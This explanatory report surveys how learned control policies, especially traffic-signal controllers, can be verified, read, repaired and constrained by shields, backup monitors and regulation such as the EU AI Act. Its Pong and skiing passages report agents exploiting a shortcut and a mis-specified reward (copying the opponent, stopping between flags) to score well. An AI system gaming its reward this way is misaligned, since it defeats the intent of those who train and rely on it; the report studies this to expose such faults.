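The proof uses induction to cover games of any length. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, it never gets past the paddle. The solver then only has to search for a ball that fails to return in time.

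The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it, a fault that the perfect test scores had not revealed. The researchers examined this counterexample and found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to send those states to a safer action, and the solver proved that the repaired policy never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed the problem with the original tree. Each check took less than five seconds.

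The results for balancing a pole on a cart were weaker. In 1.5 seconds, the solver proved that a tree with a single question keeps the pole close to upright, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step task and under a linear approximation of the dynamics.

They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to its balance point after a small disturbance. The tree and its teacher both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore trained a new tree to imitate a classical controller with a stability guarantee. They proved in 3.9 seconds that the new tree restores balance from any state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of the balance point. This proof also approximated the dynamics, though more closely.

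### What network verifiers can do now

Network verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. An early test of Reluplex used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the checks took days and others never finished. At the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the network met the requirement in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

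The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting and uses a graphics processor to work on many cases at once. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including all those in the table below. The time limits for the last four rows are averages.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Requirement | Time limit | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about advice | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 |
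| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability | About 30 seconds | 68 | 12 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A safe state leads only to safe states | About 90 seconds | 6 | 6 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to a linear formula | 15 minutes | 59 | 1 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to pixels do not change the label | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 |

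An ACAS Xu network has nearly as many weights as the example traffic network with two layers of 100 units, but only 5 inputs instead of 50. Properties of a traffic network's single decisions can therefore probably be proved, at least over limited ranges of traffic. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner handled the huge image classifier, for which some requirements let only one pixel change. But it settled only 38 of 60 problems about another set of image classifiers, and those 60 deliberately included problems it had failed to solve before.

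A verifier can also test whether an ordinary network is monotone. The winner proved all 194 requirements for a group of networks that manage databases and video streaming. Some of these requirements were that a larger input must give a larger output. On a benchmark named "monotonic ACAS Xu", four tools found counterexamples to all 50 requirements. The organisers had not yet received a description of this benchmark, but its name and these results suggest that the collision networks are not monotone.

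The safety certificates in the table come from 2025 work by Yujie Yang and others, who merge the policy, the dynamics and the safety limits into one network. They also train a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier checks that no marked state breaks a limit and that the policy never leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. By induction, as in toy Pong, a system that starts in a marked state then stays within the limits for any number of steps. However, these tasks have at most six state variables, while an intersection has dozens.

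Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. On a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, the winner reported proofs of 34 requirements out of 50, while two other tools reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one requirement was reported as both proved and violated. Rounding probably explains this, because the competition gives credit for counterexamples that fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001. An engineer can guard against such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter requirement than she needs.

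### Repairing a policy when the proof fails

A failed proof does not always show which action to change. The mistake may come many steps before the accident, as when a car approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches backwards for the mistake. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into small cells and take one fixed action in each.

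The verifier starts from the set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later. It repeats this until the set includes an unsafe state or stops growing. If the set stops growing first, the controller is safe for any length of time. If the set includes an unsafe state, the method looks for a safer action at that step, then at each earlier step in turn, until it finds an action that lets the system stay safe. It then changes the actions only in the cells involved.

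On a cruise-control task with two state variables, the method repaired five trained controllers and proved that none of them would hit the car in front. This took 19 seconds on average when the method was given only the rule against collisions and could use only full braking as a remedy. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained ordinary neural controllers with a method designed to encourage safety, and all of them had failures in tests.

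Another controller, for a simulated car, had behaved safely in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. A 42-second repair that changed 39 cells let the verifier prove the controller safe. The violation may not have been real, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones and can include states the car never reaches. This approximation can cause false alarms, but not a false proof about the modelled system. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few variables and consider larger ones the most important remaining challenge.

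### Stability from a monotone controller

In some systems, the form of the policy is enough to prove that it obeys a rule before training starts. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) studies power grids, in which the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Controllers at many points in the grid respond by adding power. Each keeps a running total *s* that grows while the frequency is too low, and adds an amount of power *u*(*s*). The total also accounts for costs at neighbouring points. It stops changing only when the frequency is back to normal and an extra unit of power costs the same everywhere.

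In the classic design, *u* is a fixed multiple of *s*. Jiang and colleagues show that the grid also remains stable when *u* is any function of *s* that is zero at zero, always increasing and limited in steepness. They use a monotone neural network for this function and train it with reinforcement learning to reduce both the initial dip in frequency and the cost of the response. The limit on steepness would rule out any term in Equation 1 with an exponent below 1, because the slope of such a term is infinite at zero.

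Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems*, extend the idea to other networks, such as a line of vehicles that must all reach the same speed. They rely on passivity, a property of many physical systems. A passive system has a quantity *W*, similar to stored energy, that obeys

d*W*/d*t* ≤ (*y* − *y*\*)(*u* − *u*\*).

Here *y* is the output, such as a vehicle's speed, *u* is the input, such as its engine's push, and *y*\* and *u*\* are their values in the desired steady state. Suppose the controller always reduces *u* when *y* rises. When the vehicle is too fast, the first factor is positive and the second is negative. When it is too slow, the signs reverse, so the product is never positive and *W* can't grow. A controller that pushed harder as the speed rose further above the target could add energy and make the system unstable. The full proof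 also has to cover the connections between vehicles.

In experiments on vehicles and power grids, the monotone networks cut the cost of reaching the steady state by at least 30 per cent compared with the best linear controllers. Cui and colleagues found that unconstrained neural networks often became unstable, and warn that a controller can look stable in training but fail later.

The stability guarantee for power grids does not extend to regulatable traffic policies. It requires the response to be monotonic and to go in a particular direction, but Definition 1 does not fix the direction, so it allows even a policy that favours the shortest queues. A traffic policy also switches between a few options instead of adjusting its response smoothly, so its stability needs a separate proof.

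### Cheaper proofs with AI

AI may reduce the work that verification requires. In two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to write the tool that came second in the 2026 competition.

AI could also help prove that policies written as code obey a rule. Xie and colleagues check their formulas for monotonicity only at sampled inputs, but a proof could cover every input. If an AI wrote the proof in a form that a separate program could check step by step, the engineer would not have to trust the AI. But a proof that a traffic program never leaves cars on a side street waiting indefinitely would still need a model of the traffic.

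### Models, teachers and requirements

Any proof about a policy in its environment depends on the model of that environment. In the competition, a small neural network simulates the drone's flight. The power-grid proof assumes that lines have no resistance and that voltages stay constant. Such simplifications can be reasonable, but they can leave out real events. A proof about waiting times at an intersection would have to assume a limit on arrivals, which the crowd from a stadium could exceed.

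A proof about a substitute does not cover the network it imitates. In toy Pong, the original network did not have the tree's fault, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others. An agency that wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree itself, unless it can prove that the network stays close enough to the tree. The taxiing-aircraft benchmark tests this kind of closeness by checking whether the network's output stays within a set margin of a linear formula. Wherever it does, a safety proof that allows for any error within that margin also covers the network.

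The engineer also has to choose the right requirement. Robustness is easy to state and check, but a policy that always gives the main street a green light is perfectly robust, even though it never lets the side street go. A three-minute limit on every wait is closer to what drivers need, but in heavy enough traffic no policy could meet it. The engineer could not tell from a counterexample whether the policy was bad or the rule impossible, so she would have to work out how long a wait is unavoidable before setting the limit.

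## Whether people can read and correct these policies

A verifier checks only the requirements someone gives it. An engineer needs some understanding of a policy to write good requirements for it and to correct it when it breaks one. Ault and colleagues assumed that a regulatable policy would provide this understanding, but they did not test the assumption with traffic engineers or anyone else. They noted that an earlier paper had made a similar assumption.

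Researchers often assume that people can read these policies without testing it. Temporal logic, for example, is a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that call rules written in it readable or transparent, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its authors. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, found that researchers who write policies as programs often just print a few examples and call them interpretable.

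### What an engineer could do with 352 parameters

Some questions about the policy for the Murray intersection are easy to answer. For example, the engineer can check the list for minus signs to confirm that no variable lowers the score of a phase pair it belongs to.

Working out a decision is much slower. The formula has 12 traffic terms for each of 11 phase pairs, so she would have to calculate 132 powers, sum them for each pair and multiply each total by its clearance factor. At five seconds a term, this would take 11 minutes, during which the controller makes 220 decisions. To see why one pair beat another, she needs only 24 terms, which is manageable with a spreadsheet. Ault and colleagues show how readable such a policy can be with an even easier example, which has two options, 16 terms and no exponents.

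Edits that look simple can have side effects. Suppose that, at the standard intersection, the queue at phase 5 (a left turn) contributes 4 points to each of the two pairs that include it, with an exponent of 0.5 in one and 2 in the other. If the engineer doubles both weights to help the left turn, the contributions become 5.7 and 16. This helps the left turn, but it also gives one of its partners an unintended advantage of more than 10 points over the other. She would probably discover this sooner by running a simulator than by reading the parameters.

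This arithmetic shows what a reader must do to follow the formula, but not how well engineers with training would do it. The available studies of human readers used other tasks, mostly games and simulated driving.

### Predicting a single action

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart. The policies were a neural network, a decision tree, and a decision list, in which the answer to each question either determines the action or leads to the next question. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how usable and interpretable it was.

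The researchers had simplified the network to spare participants frustration, making its weights binary and removing its activation functions. Participants still rated the tree and the list significantly higher and finished significantly faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given it. But Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not how many answers were correct, so these results don't show whether participants read the tree and the list more accurately.

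*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) measured how accurately 231 people recruited online could predict the actions of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options each time. They then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements. The policy was small, and came from a collection of trees that online workers had written by filling in at most 15 boxes with questions and actions.

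People answered between 1.1 and 1.3 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with either kind of text, but they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. People with little computing experience had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". An agency that asked its engineers which format they liked best could end up choosing one that they read less accurately.

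Another result is relevant to how auditors should first be shown a policy. Before the task, some participants watched a video of a car reaching the finish line and others watched one of a car crashing, with the same policy driving both. Watching the successful drive improved people's attitude towards the policy but not their predictions.

The most recent of these studies is hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to infer the action of a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man in four states, and recorded their answers, their times and their trust in the tree. They present the results as charts and state no overall accuracy. The questions also do not match the published tree. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, many of them in the thousands. Participants could not have evaluated the tree's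 first test with those values, so they probably used a different version. They also rated only one kind of readable policy, so the study cannot show whether a tree is easier to follow than the alternatives.

In all three experiments, the researchers chose the states. An engineer preparing for a crowd leaving a stadium has to work out which states matter and then judge the policy across all of them.

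### Judging a whole policy

Siu and colleagues studied a task closer to this one. They used a grid version of capture the flag, in which blue players have to avoid red ones, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants read a specification, which is a set of rules that blue's plan must satisfy, and judged whether every plan that satisfied it would win. Suppose the rules require blue only to avoid the red players and reach the flag. Some plans that follow these rules never bring the flag home, so the specification is invalid.

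The 62 participants each judged 30 specifications. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

People usually recognised valid specifications but missed most of the ones that allowed blue to lose. Most of the errors were of this second kind, which is the more serious one for an auditor. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer checking whether a traffic policy always gives a side street a green light within three minutes could make the same mistake. She might picture an ordinary afternoon, see that the light turns green in time, and answer yes.

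Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy, though they preferred the English. Familiarity with formal logic helped a little, but the 13 participants who knew it best were highly confident in their answers whether they were right or wrong.

These specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Length had no significant effect on accuracy within that range, so the result does not imply that people would do even worse with 352 parameters. A specification also allows many plans, while a traffic policy picks one action in each state, but both require the reader to consider every case.

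People seem to find it easier to consider one case at a time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Ben Greenman and others, in which people decided whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those readers were right more often, although they had training in logic and only two answers to choose from.

Teaching people differently has not solved the problem so far. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people learn by working through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, but it did not differ significantly between people who had active learning, active learning with feedback, or neither. The improvement on the earlier 45 per cent must therefore have come mostly from something else, such as a different set-up or different participants.

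Siu and colleagues propose three other remedies. Readers could compare several specifications and pick the valid one, which might weaken their tendency to judge any specification valid. Designers could show examples of the resulting behavior next to the rules. Readers could also be trained to look for violations, as people are in auditing and quality assurance. All three would be easy to try with traffic policies.

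### Noticing a fault that good scores hide

The best example of a readable policy exposing a fault comes from the game Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents agents that first convert the screen into properties a person can name, such as the position of the ball or the vertical distance between the two paddles. A decision tree, extracted from a small neural network with VIPER, then chooses an action using only these properties.

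The agents played well, scoring 17.2 out of 21 on average. But when the researchers followed a decision through the tree, they found that the tree compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. They then discovered that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball were 99.6 per cent correlated, so an agent could play well by copying its opponent.

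To test this reading, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary neural networks trained on the screen images, which means these networks had also come to depend on the opponent. Importance maps for those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The maps showed only that the opponent's position mattered, while the tree also showed how the agent used it.

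Ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault, because the opponent is always visible in the standard game. A traffic policy could learn a similar shortcut. If two queues almost always grow together in the training data, the policy might respond to the wrong one, and nobody would notice until roadworks closed one of the streets.

This is a single success by people who had built the agents, knew the game and could run any experiment. It shows that a readable form can expose a hidden fault, but not how often an outside auditor would find one. Measuring that would require planting known faults in policies and counting how many outside auditors find, which none of the studies above did.

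### Making a correct edit

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the Pong agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents scored 17.5 in the standard game and could also play against an invisible opponent. The researchers used the tree to diagnose the problem but corrected it by changing the inputs, whereas Bastani and colleagues had repaired their Pong tree by editing it directly.

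Even people who understand a fault can get the correction wrong. In a skiing game, an agent had not learned to pass between pairs of flags, which the game rewards only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, and its average score rose from about −23,000 to −6,530, fairly close to the human score of −4,336. The first change had seemed reasonable, and they discovered the mistake only by watching the retrained agent.

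Some evidence suggests that people without specialist training can write a policy from scratch. The online workers who supplied the highway trees for Tambwekar and colleagues had seen only pictures and a description of the task. The researchers used between 15 and 25 of these policies as starting points for reinforcement learning, and the best of them earned a higher reward than a randomly initialised tree both before and after training. But the best policies are weak evidence of what a typical person would write, and writing a new policy is a different task from changing one line of a working policy without spoiling the rest.

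Ault and colleagues have that second job in mind when they suggest raising a weight for a short turning lane. A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give traffic engineers a policy with a known fault, let them change its parameters, and then simulate days of traffic that the engineers had not seen. A second group could try to correct a neural network by changing its reward and retraining it. The comparison would show whether the readable form leads to better corrections and how often an edit makes something else worse.

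### Language models as readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often compute a stand-in for readability. Kohler and colleagues used decision time and program size. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used measures such as the size of the explanations they extracted from robot policies. Researchers can also have a language model try to read the policy.

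Bashir and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-4. One copy of the model explains a program in plain language, without going line by line. A second copy tries to reconstruct the program from that explanation and a description of the programming language, without seeing the original. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon, which could reveal the code. The score measures how closely the reconstructed program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts.

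They applied the method to policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. They made less readable versions by adding lines of code that did nothing. The table shows the share of game states in which the rebuilt policy chose the same actions as the original.

| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search program | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
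| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fall as expected. The baseline for judging them is about 73 per cent, the share of states in which two different policies from the search program's collection agree, partly because many actions in the game are routine. With 23 useless lines added, GPT-4's explanation therefore predicted the actions no better than a different policy picked at random. This matters for policies that language models write as code, because their revisions tend to accumulate lines that have no effect.

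Bashir and colleagues did not compare the scores with human readers' performance, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. They note that a language model's training may cover far more about strategy games than the policy's readers know. This problem has probably grown since 2023, because a stronger model might rebuild a program that no engineer could follow, which would give the program a high readability score.

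A fluent explanation can also add very little. Qian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, explain their policies in words. For one decision in Ms. Pac-Man, it said that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This accurately describes the path through the tree, but the features have no plain meaning, so the reader learns nothing about ghosts, pellets or the maze. The paper reports no test of whether such explanations helped anyone.

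Language models may be more useful for finding faults, because each one they report is easy to check. An engineer could ask a model to read a traffic policy and list states in which the policy would keep a long queue at red while an empty street has green. She could then test each state on the controller, so a false alarm would waste only a few seconds. If the model found nothing, she would still need a verifier to rule the fault out.

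## Outside limits, legal rules and practice in deployment

An engineer who can't rule out faults in a neural network may still be able to keep them from causing harm. She can leave the network in control but restrict its actions from outside, using rules much simpler than the network. This is the main alternative to replacing the network with a constrained substitute.

### Blocking unsafe actions

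A shield checks every action before it takes effect. Mohammed Alshiekh and others applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. Suppose that no street may wait more than 180 seconds for a green light. Every three seconds, a shielded traffic controller would go through these steps:

1. The network scores every phase pair.
2. The shield rejects any pair that would break the limit or make it impossible to keep later.
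3. The controller gives green to the highest-scoring pair that is left.

The second step requires looking ahead. If changing the lights takes six seconds, the shield must force the change by the time a street has waited 174 seconds. If two conflicting streets reach 174 seconds together, only one can get its green in time, so the shield must act before then. Its designers therefore work out in advance all the states from which the controller can still keep every limit. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of those states.

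This calculation does not involve the network. For a limit on waiting, it needs only the current lights, the time each street has waited and the time a change takes, even if the network uses 50 measurements. A rule about collisions between vehicles would also need a model of how the vehicles move. If the network trains with the shield in place, it may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Loosening the shield later could then expose faults that had not mattered until then.

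The traffic controller of Ault and colleagues has outside limits of this sort, which forbid conflicting greens and missing yellows. These limits held both before the formula was trained and when the controller picked phase pairs at random. They would also hold for a neural network, so the danger of a crash between crossing streams of traffic is no reason to prefer a readable formula.

### Handing over to a backup

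A run-time monitor watches the whole system and switches control to a simpler backup controller when it detects danger. Lui Sha described this design in 2001 as a way of using simplicity to control complexity. The engineer must prove that the backup is safe and that the monitor switches early enough, but need not prove anything about the network.

The difficult part is deciding when the backup should take over. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres before braking, so the monitor has to act when the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. With a threshold of 40 metres, the car would crash even though the backup braked as designed. With a very cautious threshold, the backup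 would do much of the driving, and the network's better performance would be lost.

American traffic signals have long had a monitor of this kind. The equipment standard NEMA TS 2 describes a separate unit in the signal cabinet that measures the voltages going to the lamps. If it detects conflicting greens or a yellow that is too short, it switches the intersection to flashing lights. The unit works the same way whatever software chooses the phases, so this part of the standard does not require a readable controller. A monitor could also check the inputs to a learned policy and switch to a pre-timed plan when a detector fails or a queue is longer than any in the training data.

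### Blending two controllers

A controller can also combine the network's action with a safer one. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, take a weighted average,

*a* = β(*s*) *a*(safe) + (1 − β(*s*)) *a*(network),

where the weight β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. Suppose that the safe controller recommends 2 units of a drug and the network recommends 6. With β at 0.9 the patient gets 2.4 units, and with β at 0.25 the patient gets 5.

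The safe controller uses an approximate model of the system, such as one built from other patients' records. At each step it plans several actions ahead, choosing a plan in which every predicted state is safe. It takes only the first action, then plans again from the new state. A second neural network sets β, which starts close to 1 in every state, so the safe controller has the most influence at first. Training then moves β towards the mixture with the highest expected reward. States that the system rarely visits have little effect on this training, so β tends to stay high in them.

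Tian and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems. It kept them safe during training even when some of the safe controller's model parameters were wrong by more than 60 per cent, and it eventually earned about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The guarantees are weaker than those of a shield. One theorem limits how far the blended policy's total reward can differ from the safe controller's, but it doesn't limit accidents. The bound is also proportional to the number of possible states, so it is of little use for a large system. Another result shows that if the network converges to the best policy, the best value of β is 0, where the safe controller has no influence. To find out when that happens, an auditor has to examine the network that sets β, which may be as hard to interpret as the one that chooses actions.

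Averaging also fails for some kinds of action. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, the average goes straight into it. Traffic light settings can't be averaged, since nothing lies halfway between a green for one street and a green for the other. A system combining two traffic controllers could only add up their scores or choose between them.

### Bad choices within the rules

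Outside limits forbid some actions but do not rank the permitted ones, and most of a traffic policy's decisions are choices among permitted actions. If two side streets have the same traffic, a policy could stay under the 180-second limit while making drivers on one street wait 170 seconds every time and drivers on the other only 20. A policy could also waste green time by changing the lights as often as the rules allow, or move as many cars as possible when the city would rather keep its buses on schedule.

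Engineers can add a rule for each of these problems, such as a maximum difference between the average waits on similar streets, but only after someone notices the problem. A log of the shield's interventions helps with this only where the network's choices break existing rules. Of the five audit tasks, outside limits therefore help mainly with limiting the policy and proving that a property holds. Each new rule also leaves the network with fewer choices, and if the rules permitted only one action in every state, they would determine the policy completely.

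### The EU AI Act

Outside limits may also affect a controller's legal position. The European Union's AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the management of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk only if its user is a road authority or operator that a member state has designated as a critical entity. Under the draft, software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing the lights is not high-risk. The draft also tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent harm.

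In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system intended solely to optimise performance has no safety function. A supplier could therefore argue that a learned traffic controller has no safety function, because it only reduces delay and separate equipment prevents conflicting greens. But under the amended Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A traffic controller's failure could do this without producing conflicting greens, by causing gridlock that traps an ambulance. The Commission's draft mentions this danger for one type of traffic control system.

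The question is unlikely to be settled soon. The European Commission issued its draft before the amendment took effect, and the companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

If a controller is high-risk, three articles bear most directly on whether people can audit it. The 2026 amendment did not change their wording.

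- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it safely.
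- Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires safeguards against harmful feedback in systems that keep learning after they enter service.

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. A supplier could use a neural network and try to comply through tests, explanations, documentation, logs and a backup controller. Article 13 comes closest to requiring a readable policy, but it refers to interpreting the output. For a traffic signal, that might only mean knowing which phase pair comes next and how reliable the choice usually is. Human oversight would have to consist of setting limits and intervening when something goes wrong, since nobody can approve a decision every three seconds.

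A controller might still fall under the Act if a readable formula replaced its network. The amended Act lists AI technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and the list includes symbolic AI and systems based on search and optimisation. A formula whose parameters came from a learning algorithm would probably still count as AI, although its supplier might find it easier to document than a network.

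Technical standards could make the requirements more precise, and a system that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act which that standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which now apply as follows.

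| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Traffic controller that enters service on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Older traffic controller intended for a public authority | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other older traffic controller | Only if its design changes significantly |
| Safety component of a new lift | From 2 August 2028 |

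Most road authorities are public bodies, so a learned controller they install before December 2027 may not have to meet these requirements until 2030.

### Aircraft, machines and cars

The AI Act leaves some products, including aircraft and road vehicles, largely to the rules of their own industries. The 2026 amendment added machinery to this group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, so the protection moves to another law.

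For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second edition of its guidance on machine learning in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers for evidence about their data, training and testing, and for explanations suited to the people who will use or investigate the system. It does not require a readable model. EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to explain a neural network's workings well enough, in which case the developer can add monitoring or a conventional backup.

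This is guidance for applicants. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards more specific rules, with separate requirements for different areas of aviation. Developers demonstrated AI systems for cockpits, safety and certification in Cologne, where EASA is based.

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) write that it does not account for machine learning, and later that software regulations prohibit a neural network policy. The second claim is stronger, because a standard with no method for approving networks makes approval uncertain and expensive but does not ban them. The gap narrowed in December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification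 for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers argue from evidence that the AI is safe enough for its purpose, and they are not restricted to interpretable models.

### A gear-shift policy as a table

Laflamme and colleagues, two of whom work at Bosch Engineering, avoided the problem by turning a neural network into look-up tables, which list an output for each range of inputs. Car makers already rely heavily on these tables in engine and transmission software. The team's policy chooses a gear for an automatic transmission from the car's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal.

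They first tried to learn a table directly with Q-learning. This worked poorly because it meant learning each entry's value separately and required choosing the ranges in advance. They then trained neural networks with PPO, rewarding low fuel use and close tracking of a set speed. To copy a network, they recorded its action at every combination of 100 values per input, a million states in total. They fitted a decision tree to these actions and converted the tree into a table.

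The conversion divides each input's range at every threshold the tree uses for that input. An input with *N* thresholds has *N* + 1 intervals, and multiplying the interval counts for all inputs gives the number of table entries. A tree that makes three comparisons per decision had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine's speed and one for the pedal, so its table had 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The results below are from the simulated driving test that the team also used for training. The test records a fault when the car strays too far from the set speed, and allows up to ten faults.

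| Gear-shift policy | Miles per gallon | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table with 30 entries | 40.88 | 0 |
| Conventional controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The table beat the conventional controller on both measures, but it kept only a little over a quarter of the network's improvement in fuel economy. Larger trees came closer, and across 34 networks they reliably matched the networks at a depth of about nine questions. But a full tree of that depth has 511 thresholds, and if these were all different and spread evenly over the three inputs, its table would have about five million entries. Small trees also did worse on driving tests that differed from the training test, while trees six questions deep held up about as well as the networks.

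The small table exposed a fault. At speeds above about 40 kilometres per hour, with the pedal no more than halfway down, the table normally selected eighth gear, but it selected fifth if the engine was running above 3,667 revolutions per minute. In the driving test, this caused a sudden downshift where the network and the conventional controller both stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues noticed the odd entry and suggested changing it to eighth, but did not report testing the correction.

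The network and the table both changed gear much more often than the conventional controller, because the reward did not include comfort or wear. This more general problem is harder to see in any single table entry. Laflamme and colleagues suggest limiting the number of shifts in a given period, which would place an outside limit on a readable policy. They tested the table only in simulation and left trials in real vehicles for later.

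A table can also be too large to read. Engineers developed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks to compress tables that took up about two gigabytes.

### Learned controllers in service

Neural networks control some real equipment without a readable substitute. In 2018 Google and its AI company DeepMind described a system that had taken over the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded combinations that broke safety limits or that it was too uncertain about, then chose the most efficient of the rest. The data centre's own control software checked the choice against limits set by the operators, who could return to conventional control at any time. The companies reported that the system cut cooling energy by about 30 per cent on average.

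This arrangement combines a shield with a backup, and the operators did not need to read the networks' weights. It also suited the task unusually well because temperatures change slowly, the building already had many sensors, and the owner of the equipment received the savings. A city installing a new traffic controller, however, has to answer to drivers, pedestrians and courts, and may have to pay for sensors first.

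Learned policies have also controlled traffic signals on real streets, mainly in trials. In Greater Manchester, the company VivaCity began testing signals controlled by reinforcement learning in 2020. Such trials show that a road authority will sometimes let a learned policy control real traffic, but they are weak evidence about how the policy would perform over years of roadworks, sensor failures and changes of staff.

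### Reasons for slow adoption

Researchers often blame opacity for the small number of learned traffic controllers in use. Ault and colleagues expected agencies to reject opaque controllers, but cite no survey of agencies and no case of an agency doing so. *SymLight* adds that drivers who do not know how the lights work may be less likely to obey them. This seems doubtful, since few drivers know how conventional signals work either.

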